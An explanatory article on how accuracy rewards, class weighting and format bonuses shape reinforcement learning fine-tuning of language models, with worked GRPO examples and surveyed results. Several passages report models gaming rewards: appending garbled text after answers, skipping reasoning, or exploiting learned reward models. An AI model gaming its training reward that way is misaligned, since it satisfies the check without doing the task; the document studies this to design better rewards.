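# Class-weighted accuracy rewards and format bonuses in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

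## Background: from a reward to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Two other stages usually come first. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate curated responses to instructions. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that models can still be weak at mathematics and code after both stages. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks because it requires only a way to check the answer, not a worked solution to copy.

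Labelling can be checked in the same way. A moderation model may label messages as harmful or harmless, and a fact-checking model may label claims as supported or unsupported by a document. A program can compare either label with the correct one. Developers often put two terms into the reward for such tasks. A class-weighted accuracy reward gives credit for a correct label, and more credit when that label is rare. A format bonus rewards output in a required structure. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained one version of a small claim-checking model with both terms. The format bonus rewarded a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and the accuracy term gave more weight to the less common label.

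What either term does to a model depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into changes, and a single example can carry most of the explanation. Take 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful and 950 harmless. People have already recorded the correct label for each. The prompt contains one message and asks the model to reason inside a pair of think tags, then to write one word, "harmful" or "harmless", inside a pair of answer tags. (A tag is a short marker in angle brackets that opens or closes a stretch of text.)

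### One training step

Suppose the prompt contains one of the 50 harmful messages. The model writes its response one token at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give different responses. Each complete response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for a single prompt form a group.

A short program then scores every rollout. It extracts the word between the answer tags and compares it with the recorded label, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the simplest accuracy reward. Other training runs get their rewards from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from a language model acting as judge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats fixed rules like this one as a separate family. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) divides the checks a program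 can make into comparing an answer with a known one, running generated code, and testing whether the output obeys a constraint. Accuracy rewards for labels are the first kind of check and format bonuses are the third.

The program returns a number for the whole response and no hint about which words to change. The algorithm therefore works by trial. It raises the probability of rollouts that scored well and lowers the probability of the others. If the group has G rollouts, and π(o_i | q) is the probability that the model gives rollout o_i in answer to prompt q, the model's parameters move in the direction

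(1/G) × the sum over the group of A_i × ∇ log π(o_i | q).

The gradient ∇ log π(o_i | q) is the change in parameters that would make rollout i more likely. The rollout's advantage, A_i, determines whether the update raises or lowers its probability, and how strongly.

The simplest choice is to use the raw reward as the advantage. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a well-known reasoning model, gives the drawback: rewards are sparse, so estimates from a handful of rollouts vary a great deal. Subtracting a baseline, the reward one would expect on that prompt, makes them steadier. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. Zhihong Shao and colleagues did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their algorithm, group relative policy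 optimisation or GRPO, takes the baseline from the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the rewards in its group.

Now suppose the group has eight rollouts, two of which correctly answer "harmful". The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The two correct rollouts are 0.75 above the mean, and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do under this formula, because each is measured relative to the group's mean.

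Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a muddled sentence of reasoning before a correct label gets the same reinforcement as the label.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh writes the advantages in closed form. If p is the share of correct rollouts in a group, a correct rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.65. If seven in eight are correct, each of them gets only +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. GRPO thus already gives large advantages to successes that are rare within their group, regardless of how many harmful messages the data contain.

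When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every r_i equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Identical rewards are common enough that *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used implementation, lists a statistic for tracking them during training. The subtraction and division together are called group normalisation, which can also cancel a class weight (see "When group normalisation cancels a class weight").

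GRPO also limits updates through clipping and a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to move a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. The KL penalty discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, but Hugging Face now sets it to zero by default, citing several studies that found the penalty unnecessary. Many current runs therefore have no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they depend more on the reward to specify good behaviour.

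Reward shaping means adding to or altering the main reward to speed up learning or steer behaviour, ideally with little effect on which behaviour is best. Yang and colleagues list format adherence, response length and readability among its usual targets.

### The DeepSeek-R1 reward

The pairing of an accuracy reward with a format reward spread from one model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* published a version that September, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The first model in the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and applied GRPO directly, with 32 questions per training step and 16 rollouts per question. The prompt described a conversation in which the assistant puts its reasoning inside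 think tags and its answer inside answer tags. The reward was a plain sum:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward,

with equal weight on the two terms. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer, which the model had to put in a specified place such as a box. For programming contests, a compiler and a set of test cases did the checking. The format reward paid for keeping the reasoning inside the think tags, which Guo and colleagues justify on the grounds that it makes the reasoning easier to identify and analyse. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks, having seen models exploit them in large-scale training.

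Over the run, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This gain made the recipe famous, but it came from the recipe as a whole and cannot be credited to the format term.

Of the 15 replication projects whose rewards are tabulated in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, eight kept the pairing of accuracy and format rewards, five used accuracy alone, and two combined accuracy with a term for length. The pairing is still in use. *As the Story Unfolds* (2026), a paper on identifying the characters in a film, adds a format reward to an accuracy reward that counts the names the model matches to the right identity.

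A fixed structure matters because the checking program only matches strings. A rollout that ends by calling a message harmless may use the word "harmful" several times before that, perhaps in the phrase "not harmful", so a program that searched the whole response for the label could give credit for the wrong answer. Answer tags mark the text to check, but they also create a new kind of failure, in which the model reaches the right label and writes it outside the tags. *Video-ToC* (2026), a successor to *DeepSeek-R1* for answering questions about videos, points out that a correct answer outside the tags may earn an accuracy reward of zero. The accuracy reward can therefore put some pressure on format, even without a separate bonus.

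### Measuring success when one label is rare

The 1,000 messages are an example of class imbalance, in which one label, or class, is much more common than the other. This makes plain accuracy a poor measure of performance, because a model that always answers "harmless" is right on 950 of the 1,000 messages (95% accuracy) but finds none of the harmful ones.

Such a model is also hard to improve. Its average accuracy reward is already 0.95 out of a possible 1, so perfect labelling would add only 0.05 per message. If it never answers "harmful", all eight rollouts on any message get the same accuracy reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has no learning signal. Even a model that sometimes labels harmful messages correctly gets few of them in training. In a training step with 32 randomly drawn messages, the number of prompts per step used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only 1.6 would be harmful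 on average, and about one step in five would contain none.

Better measures use four counts, which make up the confusion matrix. With "harmful" as the positive label, true positives (TP) are harmful messages that the model labels harmful, and false negatives (FN) are harmful messages that it labels harmless. False positives (FP) are harmless messages that it labels harmful, and true negatives (TN) are harmless messages that it labels harmless.

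Recall is the share of a class that the model finds. For harmful messages it is TP / (TP + FN), and for harmless ones TN / (TN + FP). Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, one per class, which is how scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in a standard machine-learning library, computes it. Rao and colleagues use the same measure for their claim checker:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)).

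The model that always answers "harmless" has a recall of 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. With two classes, any constant answer scores 50%, however unbalanced the data. A model that varies its answers can also score 50%, because any two recalls that add up to 100% give that average. Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of exactly 50.0 for MiniCheck-7B, a larger claim checker, on a set of scientific claims. The model therefore did no better than a constant answer, though it may not have given the same answer every time.

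Precision is the share of the model's "harmful" labels that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). It matters to whoever has to deal with the false alarms. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number for one class, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, treating each in turn as the positive one and counting rare and common classes equally.

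The following table applies these measures to the constant answer and to two invented models that do try to find harmful messages.

| | Always "harmless" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 30 | 45 |
| False negatives | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| False positives | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| True negatives | 950 | 920 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Recall on harmful | 0% | 60% | 90% |
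| Precision on harmful | undefined | 50% | 32.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78.4% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 48.7% | 75.9% | 70.9% |

Accuracy cannot distinguish Model A from a model that never predicts the rare class. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 can, but they rank Models A and B differently. Model B catches 15 more harmful messages than Model A but raises 65 more false alarms. Those false alarms barely lower balanced accuracy, because they are a small part of the 950 harmless messages, so Model B scores well above Model A. Model A scores higher on macro-F1, because the same false alarms reduce precision on the small harmful class. A training method that increases recall but adds false alarms can therefore raise one score and lower the other. Which model is better depends on how serious a missed harmful message is compared with a false alarm, which none of these measures can determine.

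## What a format bonus pays for

A format bonus is a function F(o) of the output text o and nothing else. The program that computes it never consults the recorded label, so on a harmful message a correctly tagged "harmless" earns as much as a correctly tagged "harmful". Designers choose which features of the text to count and how many points to attach to each. Four possible responses to one of the 50 harmful messages show how much those choices matter:

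- **Wrong label:** a few sentences of reasoning inside think tags, then "harmless" inside answer tags.
- **Empty reasoning:** a pair of think tags with nothing between them, then "harmful" inside answer tags.
- **Trailing text:** reasoning and "harmful", both correctly tagged, then stray text as long as everything before it.
- **No answer tags:** reasoning inside think tags, then the bare word "harmful".

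Three of the four responses reach the right label. An accuracy reward based only on the text inside the answer tags is given to only two of them, because the last response states its label without tags.

### Ways to score structure

The simplest bonus is all or nothing:

F(o) = 1 if o matches a pattern, and 0 otherwise.

The pattern is usually a regular expression, a compact notation for describing sets of strings. The function in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* checks only that think tags enclose the reasoning, so a response with no answer tags can still get full marks. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) uses a much stricter check, which requires a reasoning block, an answer block, the chart type and the chart's data as a table in JSON (a text notation for structured data). A response that fails any of these requirements gets 0.

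A format check can accept the pattern anywhere in the response, which allows trailing text, or require it to match the whole response. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on clinical decisions, and *Video-FLAIR* (2026), on reasoning about video, both require a whole-response match. The *CLR-voyance* pattern still accepts an empty pair of think tags. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) rules this out by requiring at least 100 characters of reasoning, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) sets minimum lengths for both the reasoning and the final answer. These minimums count characters, so 100 characters of filler would pass a 100-character minimum.

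Partial credit pays for pieces of the structure. *SATQuest* (2025), on logic problems, gives code adapted from Open-R1, Hugging Face's reproduction of *DeepSeek-R1*:

F(o) = 0.25 × the number of the four tags that appear exactly once.

A second function in the same code gives a reward equal to the share of the response that falls inside the required pattern, so stray text lowers the score in proportion to its length. *Saliency-R1* (2025) awards 0.5 for well-formed blocks and 0.5 for valid content inside the answer tags. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) uses three reward levels and gives 0.5 to a response that lacks one part of the format. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) adds 0.1 for a non-empty reasoning block, compared with 2.0 for a correct answer.

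Partial credit gives GRPO something to learn from early in training. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two have think tags but no answer tags and six have no tags at all. An all-or-nothing bonus and the accuracy reward are both zero for all eight, so every advantage is zero. The tag count gives 0.5 to the first two rollouts and 0 to the other six. After group normalisation, the two get advantages of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. These are the same values as when two rollouts in eight had the correct label, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between half a point and a whole one. However, a tag count ignores order, so it would give full marks to a response that put its answer before its reasoning.

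Some bonuses also subtract points. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses a sum of this form:

F(o) = (for each required tag, +0.5 if it appears exactly once, otherwise −0.5)
+ (1 if the tags are in the right order, otherwise 0)
+ (+0.5 if the response starts with the right tag, otherwise −1)
+ (+0.5 if it ends with the closing answer tag, otherwise −1).

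Negative rewards have no special effect in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant. Used alone, a format bonus of −1 or +1 produces exactly the same advantages as one of 0 or 1. The choice matters when the bonus is added to an accuracy reward of 0 or 1, because a bonus of −1 or +1 makes the gap between good and bad format twice the gap between a right and a wrong label. *Video-FLAIR* has a wide gap of this kind because, besides its all-or-nothing bonus, it adds a separate term that gives −2 for an invalid format and up to +0.5 for a valid one.

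All these bonuses assume a single required structure. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, trained small mathematics models on many structures at once. For each question their program draws a prompt template at random, from a pool of 13 for two of the models and 35 for the third. The bonus becomes F_k(o), where k is the template:

- Templates with think and answer tags typically pay 0.25 per tag.
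- Some templates already contain the opening think tag, which leaves three tags for the model to write, usually at 1/3 each.
- Some ask for a fixed phrase, such as "The final answer is:", and pay 1 if it appears exactly once.
- Most free-form templates pay a constant 1.

All the rollouts in a group share a template, so the constant raises every reward and the group mean by the same amount and cancels out of the advantages. It only serves to keep rewards on the same scale across templates. Lu and colleagues don't check the order of the tags, because they found that models get it right anyway. But when they kept the varied prompts and removed the format rewards, the model largely ignored the template instructions and wrote free-form reasoning.

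The following table gives the score of each response. Scores in the row with penalties come from the formula above, applied to the four tags of the running example, and can range from −4 to 4.

| | Wrong label | Empty reasoning | Trailing text | No answer tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward, for comparison | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern anywhere in the response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern covers the whole response | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
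| Whole response, at least 100 characters of reasoning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 per tag | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of text inside the pattern | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| *PrAg-PO*, think tag already open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| *PrAg-PO*, free-form template | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The response with the wrong label gets full marks from every bonus, and the one with no reasoning loses them only where the bonus requires a minimum length. Text after the answer does not reduce the bonus in four of the eight rows.

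### How strict to be

Free trailing text caused trouble in Ring-Zero, a July 2026 project to train reasoning models of up to a trillion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, paid 1 for a correct answer and 1 for correct format. On a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, they compared two specifications of the format. The looser one required a think block and put no restriction on what followed. The stricter one required a think block and an answer block, and the response had to end straight after the closing answer tag. (A model ends a response by producing a special end-of-sequence token, so a program can check for this.)

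Under the looser specification, responses rapidly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. When Tang and colleagues read the raw text, they found that the model was adding garbled text after its answer and never stopping. The stricter specification prevented this, and they used it for every stage of training.

The looser reward gave the model no incentive to end its response, and the training loss may have favored longer responses. In the first stage of Ring-Zero, the loss was summed over all tokens without dividing by response length, so a long successful response changed the model more than a short one. Tang and colleagues link this loss to growing response length in other experiments, but they do not mention it in the format comparison.

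The stricter specification added both answer tags and a stopping rule, so the experiment cannot show that the stopping rule alone solved the problem. Tang and colleagues also write that only properly terminated rollouts received any credit. If so, a rollout had to pass the format check to earn the accuracy reward, although their formula simply adds the two terms (see "Combining the two terms").

Lu and colleagues got the opposite result with a rule aimed at the same fault. They gave a bonus of 1 only if no more than 70 characters followed the final answer, and training could then collapse early, with much worse results. They recommend simple additive bonuses and warn that regular expressions and conditional rules can reduce reasoning accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the Ring-Zero experiment because their models had fewer than two billion parameters and they give no figures for the comparison.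 The results may also differ because a closing tag marks a definite place to stop, whereas a 70-character limit penalises an ordinary concluding sentence that runs slightly too long. Neither paper tests that explanation.

A format reward can also combine a strict check with a soft one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to put each sentence of an answer inside tags and follow it with a tagged confidence between 0 and 1. Their strict reward is +1 for a perfectly formatted output and −1 for any other. Their soft reward runs from 0 down to −1, depending on the violations, and so ranks the imperfect outputs, which would otherwise all score the same.

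The strict and soft format rewards each have a weight of 3. The main objective has a weight of 12 and rewards the model for stating a confidence that matches how consistently it makes the same claim when sampled repeatedly. A single formatting error therefore lowers the total reward by at least 6 points, half the maximum for the main objective. In an early experiment with one 8-billion-parameter model, the score for this match, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 with both format rewards, 0.55 without the soft one, and 0.48 without the strict one. Liu and colleagues report that removing either reward led to malformed outputs with few valid confidence scores.

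Even with both rewards, ordinary reinforcement learning often produced models that wrote gibberish after a tag they had failed to close. Liu and colleagues tried subtracting a point when more than 5, 10 or 20 words followed an unclosed tag, with weights of up to 5, but none of the settings helped. A penalty for writing too many sentences also failed. They dropped both penalties and taught the format by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

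### Teaching the format beforehand

For that earlier stage, Liu and colleagues had the model answer 200 questions from each of their ten evaluation tasks. A program then split the answers into sentences and added the tags and confidence scores. They trained on 1,800 of the resulting 2,000 examples and held out the rest. They wanted the model to learn the unusual format, use it across different tasks and keep to suitable lengths.

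With the full method, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.83 on the confidence measure after this stage and about 0.69 without it. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. Without the special selection of training data, this stage raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.70 to 0.76, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.78 either way. The gains may not come from format alone, since the examples also contained good confidence scores for the tasks used in the evaluation.

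Supervised fine-tuning makes the right structure likely but doesn't guarantee it. In *STAGE*, Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) fine-tuned models to turn reports into JSON that follows a given schema, which specifies the fields and their types. After training on 18,560 examples, Qwen3-4B followed the schema in 98.2% of cases, up from 91.2%. The main difficulty is finding suitable examples. When the researchers trained the same model on three other JSON datasets, schema compliance fell by 6.8, 16.2 and 47.9 percentage points. A format bonus needs no examples, but it can reinforce a structure only after the model has produced at least part of it by chance.

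### Constraining the output with a grammar

Constrained decoding enforces a structure without any training. A grammar defines which outputs are valid, and before each token is sampled, the decoder removes every option that would break the grammar. If a developer used this during reinforcement learning, every finished rollout would have the required structure and earn the same bonus for it, so the bonus would cancel within the group.

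The guarantee does not cover every case. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that a model can keep producing blank space or repeated text that the grammar allows and never finish, and that smaller models do this more often. The decoder that Ahn and colleagues used could not handle 53 of their 851 schemas. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) presents a decoder whose output was 100% valid JSON on all three models tested, but it was slower than simple methods of removing tokens.

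A more serious problem is that removing tokens one step at a time can change which answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose only the single words "harmful" and "harmless" are valid, and the model starts with each half the time. After "harmful" it stops in 10% of cases and otherwise adds a qualification, which the grammar forbids. After "harmless" it stops in 90% of cases. Without constraints, the model gives a valid "harmful" 5% of the time and a valid "harmless" 45% of the time, so "harmful" makes up 10% of its valid answers. Under constrained decoding, the model still starts with each word half the time but must then stop, so "harmful" rises to 50%. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) attributes this distortion to the decoder ignoring how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. In a classifier, the distortion could shift the balance between labels without any change in the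 model.

The measured effects of output formats on accuracy vary greatly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the effect of asking for JSON from that of enforcing it. The effect of asking ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing a grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), even the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 4 got only 35.0% of outputs right at the first attempt under constraint, compared with 92.5% when it wrote JSON freely, although some weaker models did better with the constraint.

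By contrast, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that grammar constraints improved results for every model tested on a benchmark of JSON tasks, with the largest gains when the grammar came from the exact schema. The tasks required JSON that followed a schema, so a structural error made the answer wrong. A grammar removes such errors but cannot improve a judgement about content.

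Ahn and colleagues compared a grammar with supervised fine-tuning on the same task. The grammar raised schema compliance by 3.1 points, but it lowered the share of completely correct outputs by 4.1 points and added about 9% to the median response time. Fine-tuning raised compliance by 7.1 points and the share of completely correct outputs by 36.2 points, with no added overhead at inference. However, the training examples came from the same source as the test, so the model learned the task from them as well as the format.

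### Relying on the answer extractor

A developer can also leave out the bonus and rely on the program that extracts the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes typical code for mathematics. The code searches for an answer in a box, then for text after "final answer", then after "answer". If it finds nothing, the accuracy reward is 0. A separate format reward gives 0.3 for an answer the program can read and 0.2 if the response contains the word "Step" or "Therefore".

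The extractor adds no term to the reward, and a model is rewarded only for giving the right answer. However, a readable wrong answer and an unreadable right one both score 0. If a group contains no readable correct answers, every rollout scores 0 and the model learns nothing about structure, whereas a format bonus could still favour the readable rollouts.

An extractor also enforces only the structure it needs to find the answer. In the running example, a response with no reasoning still earns the full reward. *Think Twice* (2025), a paper on training models to judge other models' responses, reports that without its format checks, the model skipped the reasoning and produced only a final answer. Learning also slowed, which the paper attributes to feedback that no longer distinguished bad reasoning from bad formatting.

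## What format bonuses do to accuracy

Accuracy often rises when a model trains on a format bonus, even though the bonus ignores the correct label. In some experiments it rises by nearly as much as when the reward checks the answers. Three effects can produce the rise. The model may give the same answers as before but write more of them inside the tags that the checking program reads. It may answer correctly more often by using ability it already had. Or it may learn to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. A developer whose software reads the tags benefits from all three, but the first does not improve the model's judgement.

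### Telling the effects apart

Suppose that before training, the model labels 40 of the same 50 harmful messages "harmful" but puts only 20 of those labels inside answer tags. After training, it labels 42 correctly and tags them all. Under a strict extractor, which looks only inside the tags, recall rises from 40% to 84%. Under a lenient extractor, which also accepts a label stated in plain text, it rises from 80% to 84%. Of the 44 points gained under the strict extractor, 40 come from better tagging and 4 from more correct labels.

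Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, made this measurement on released models. The main result covers four pairs, each consisting of a base model with about 7 billion parameters and a successor trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu had both models in each pair answer multiple-choice questions on other subjects, then scored the same outputs twice. One score came from extractors copied from public code, most of which look first for an answer in a LaTeX box. The other came from a single lenient extractor that accepts an answer in the box or in the text. The share of the gain due to format is

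format share = (gain with the public extractor − gain with the lenient extractor) / gain with the public extractor.

On a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when answers were extracted only from the box and 9.8 points with the lenient extractor, so the format share was 68%. Across 46 such comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with box-only extraction and 4.0 with the lenient extractor, and the pooled format share was 82%. The pooled share was 77% when language models were used to read the responses in place of the lenient extractor.

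Three of the four trained models were rewarded only for correct answers, with no format bonus, and still learned to box their answers.

The format share varies widely between models. It was only 2.1% on a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to. The share also depends on the extractor. For the science questions above, a public extractor that also accepts letters in the text showed a gain of 1.0 point, and one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8 points. Even a lenient extractor can fail. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training moved answers out of the places the extractor searched, which produced a measured loss of 19 points. A large disagreement between two extractors is therefore a reason to read the responses, but it does not precisely measure how much of the change is due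 to format.

Researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to separate existing ability from new ability. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@64 unchanged, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This test works poorly for classification, because a model guessing randomly between two labels includes the right one among eight samples 99.6% of the time. A more useful baseline for a classifier is the untrained model's accuracy under its best prompt, scored with a lenient extractor.

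### Training on format alone

The strongest evidence that format rewards help comes from mathematics. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on a format reward that did not use the correct answers. The reward was 1 if the response contained a box with valid mathematical content and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same models on a correctness reward. They also added a length reward to the format reward in some runs. The length reward peaked when a response filled half the maximum length and fell to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response could not earn a positive total.

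The following table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Its last column is the gain from format alone as a share of the gain from correctness.

| Model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Format gain as share of correctness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
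| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only and correctness runs were almost indistinguishable for the first 15 training steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved over the next 85 steps.

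Much of the accuracy gain seems to come from better formatting. In a separate test by Xin and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, format-only training raised the share of well-formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and the share of correct answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. If a malformed answer always counts as wrong, then 70.7% of the well-formatted answers were correct before training and 72.8% afterwards. Better formatting alone would account for about 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained in accuracy. The correctness reward raised the share of well-formatted answers that were correct to 77.9%, so it improved the answers themselves considerably more.

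The size of the gain also depends on how one measures the untrained model. The 8.4-point gain comes from sampled responses. When the model always chose its most probable next token, format-only training appeared to add 21.8 points on the same problems, because the untrained model scored only 50.8%. The prompt can affect the gain even more. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 1.0% of MATH-500 under the template that Xin and colleagues used, and 27.4% after format-only training. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.4% for the same model with a different prompt, before any reinforcement learning. A better prompt could therefore have produced most of the apparent gain.

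The pass@64 results also suggest that the model was drawing on existing ability. With 64 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 both before and after format-only training, though a score that high leaves little room to detect new ability. On the 2024 AIME, its score went from 63.3% to 66.7% after format-only training, one more problem out of 30, while the correctness reward raised it to 73.3%.

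Adding a length reward helped most models, but the comparison with correctness is less impressive than it first looks. Xin and colleagues report that format and length together reached at least 92% of the score from correctness on every model. That ratio includes what the model could do before training, and the untrained 72-billion-parameter model already had 87%. Measured by gains, format and length achieved 78% of the improvement from correctness on that model and 85% on Llama. Their lead over correctness on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes largely from the AIME, where the lead is two extra problems.

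Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for these gains. Xin and colleagues repeatedly sampled responses from the model, kept the well-formatted ones and fine-tuned the model on them. The model then scored 71.3% on MATH-500, about the same as with the format reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of worked solutions gave 51.3%, worse than no training.

### Gains from rewards with no information

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, tested several rewards that depend little or not at all on correctness. One rewarded the model only for producing a boxed expression. Lyu reports that it raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 13.8 points, about half the gain from a reward based on correct answers. This is weaker evidence for format rewards than it seems, because rewards assigned at random produced a larger gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate,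 puts that gain at 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards.

The gains from random rewards also depended on the model family. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains on Qwen largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

- Clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, may amplify habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which suits these problems.
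- The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The model may simply be strong enough to improve under almost any reward. Some non-Qwen models have gained too, and the clipping effect may be too small to explain much.

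*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation and tries to explain how training without useful rewards could bring out answers the model had stored. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random, format-only and incorrect rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although the model almost never used code before or after training. This result complicates the account based on code but fits the view that such rewards work when the model is already well suited to the task.

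The prompt template also explains part of the result. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments, the trained Qwen model mostly recovered the accuracy that the untrained model had with no template. Random-reward training can produce this recovery if the prompt already brings out some useful behaviour and a few random updates happen to reinforce it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports this explanation with tests on several model families.

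Neither clipping nor memorisation fully explains the results of Xin and colleagues. In one run with the format and length rewards, they switched clipping off, and average accuracy was still 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with clipping. On three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unlikely to have seen, training with only the format reward raised average accuracy from 5.2% to 14.6%, and training with the correctness reward raised it to 16.3%. However, they did not test a random reward, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement depended on rewarding format in particular.

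### Format rewards with and without labels

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics, where a base model may be able to solve a problem but keep writing after reaching the answer. Yao, Huang and colleagues tested format rewards on a wider range of tasks in *ReFF* (2025). They built FormatBench, a benchmark of ten tasks, each with a program that checks format, and trained Llama-3-8B using PPO with a KL penalty rather than GRPO. The reward was +1 for an output that passed the check and −1 for one that failed.

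Two of the tasks had labelled training data, which allowed a direct comparison with supervised fine-tuning. In named entity recognition, the model tags the names of people, places and organisations. In caption segmentation, it divides text into subtitle lines of at most 42 characters. The table gives the percentage of outputs in the correct format and the F1 score for content.

| Training | Entities: format | Entities: F1 | Captions: format | Captions: F1 |
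|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 88.3 | 21.6 | 47.3 |
| Format reward only | 99.8 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning on labels | 99.0 | 95.9 | 38.2 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then format reward | 99.2 | 95.2 | 75.5 | 61.6 |

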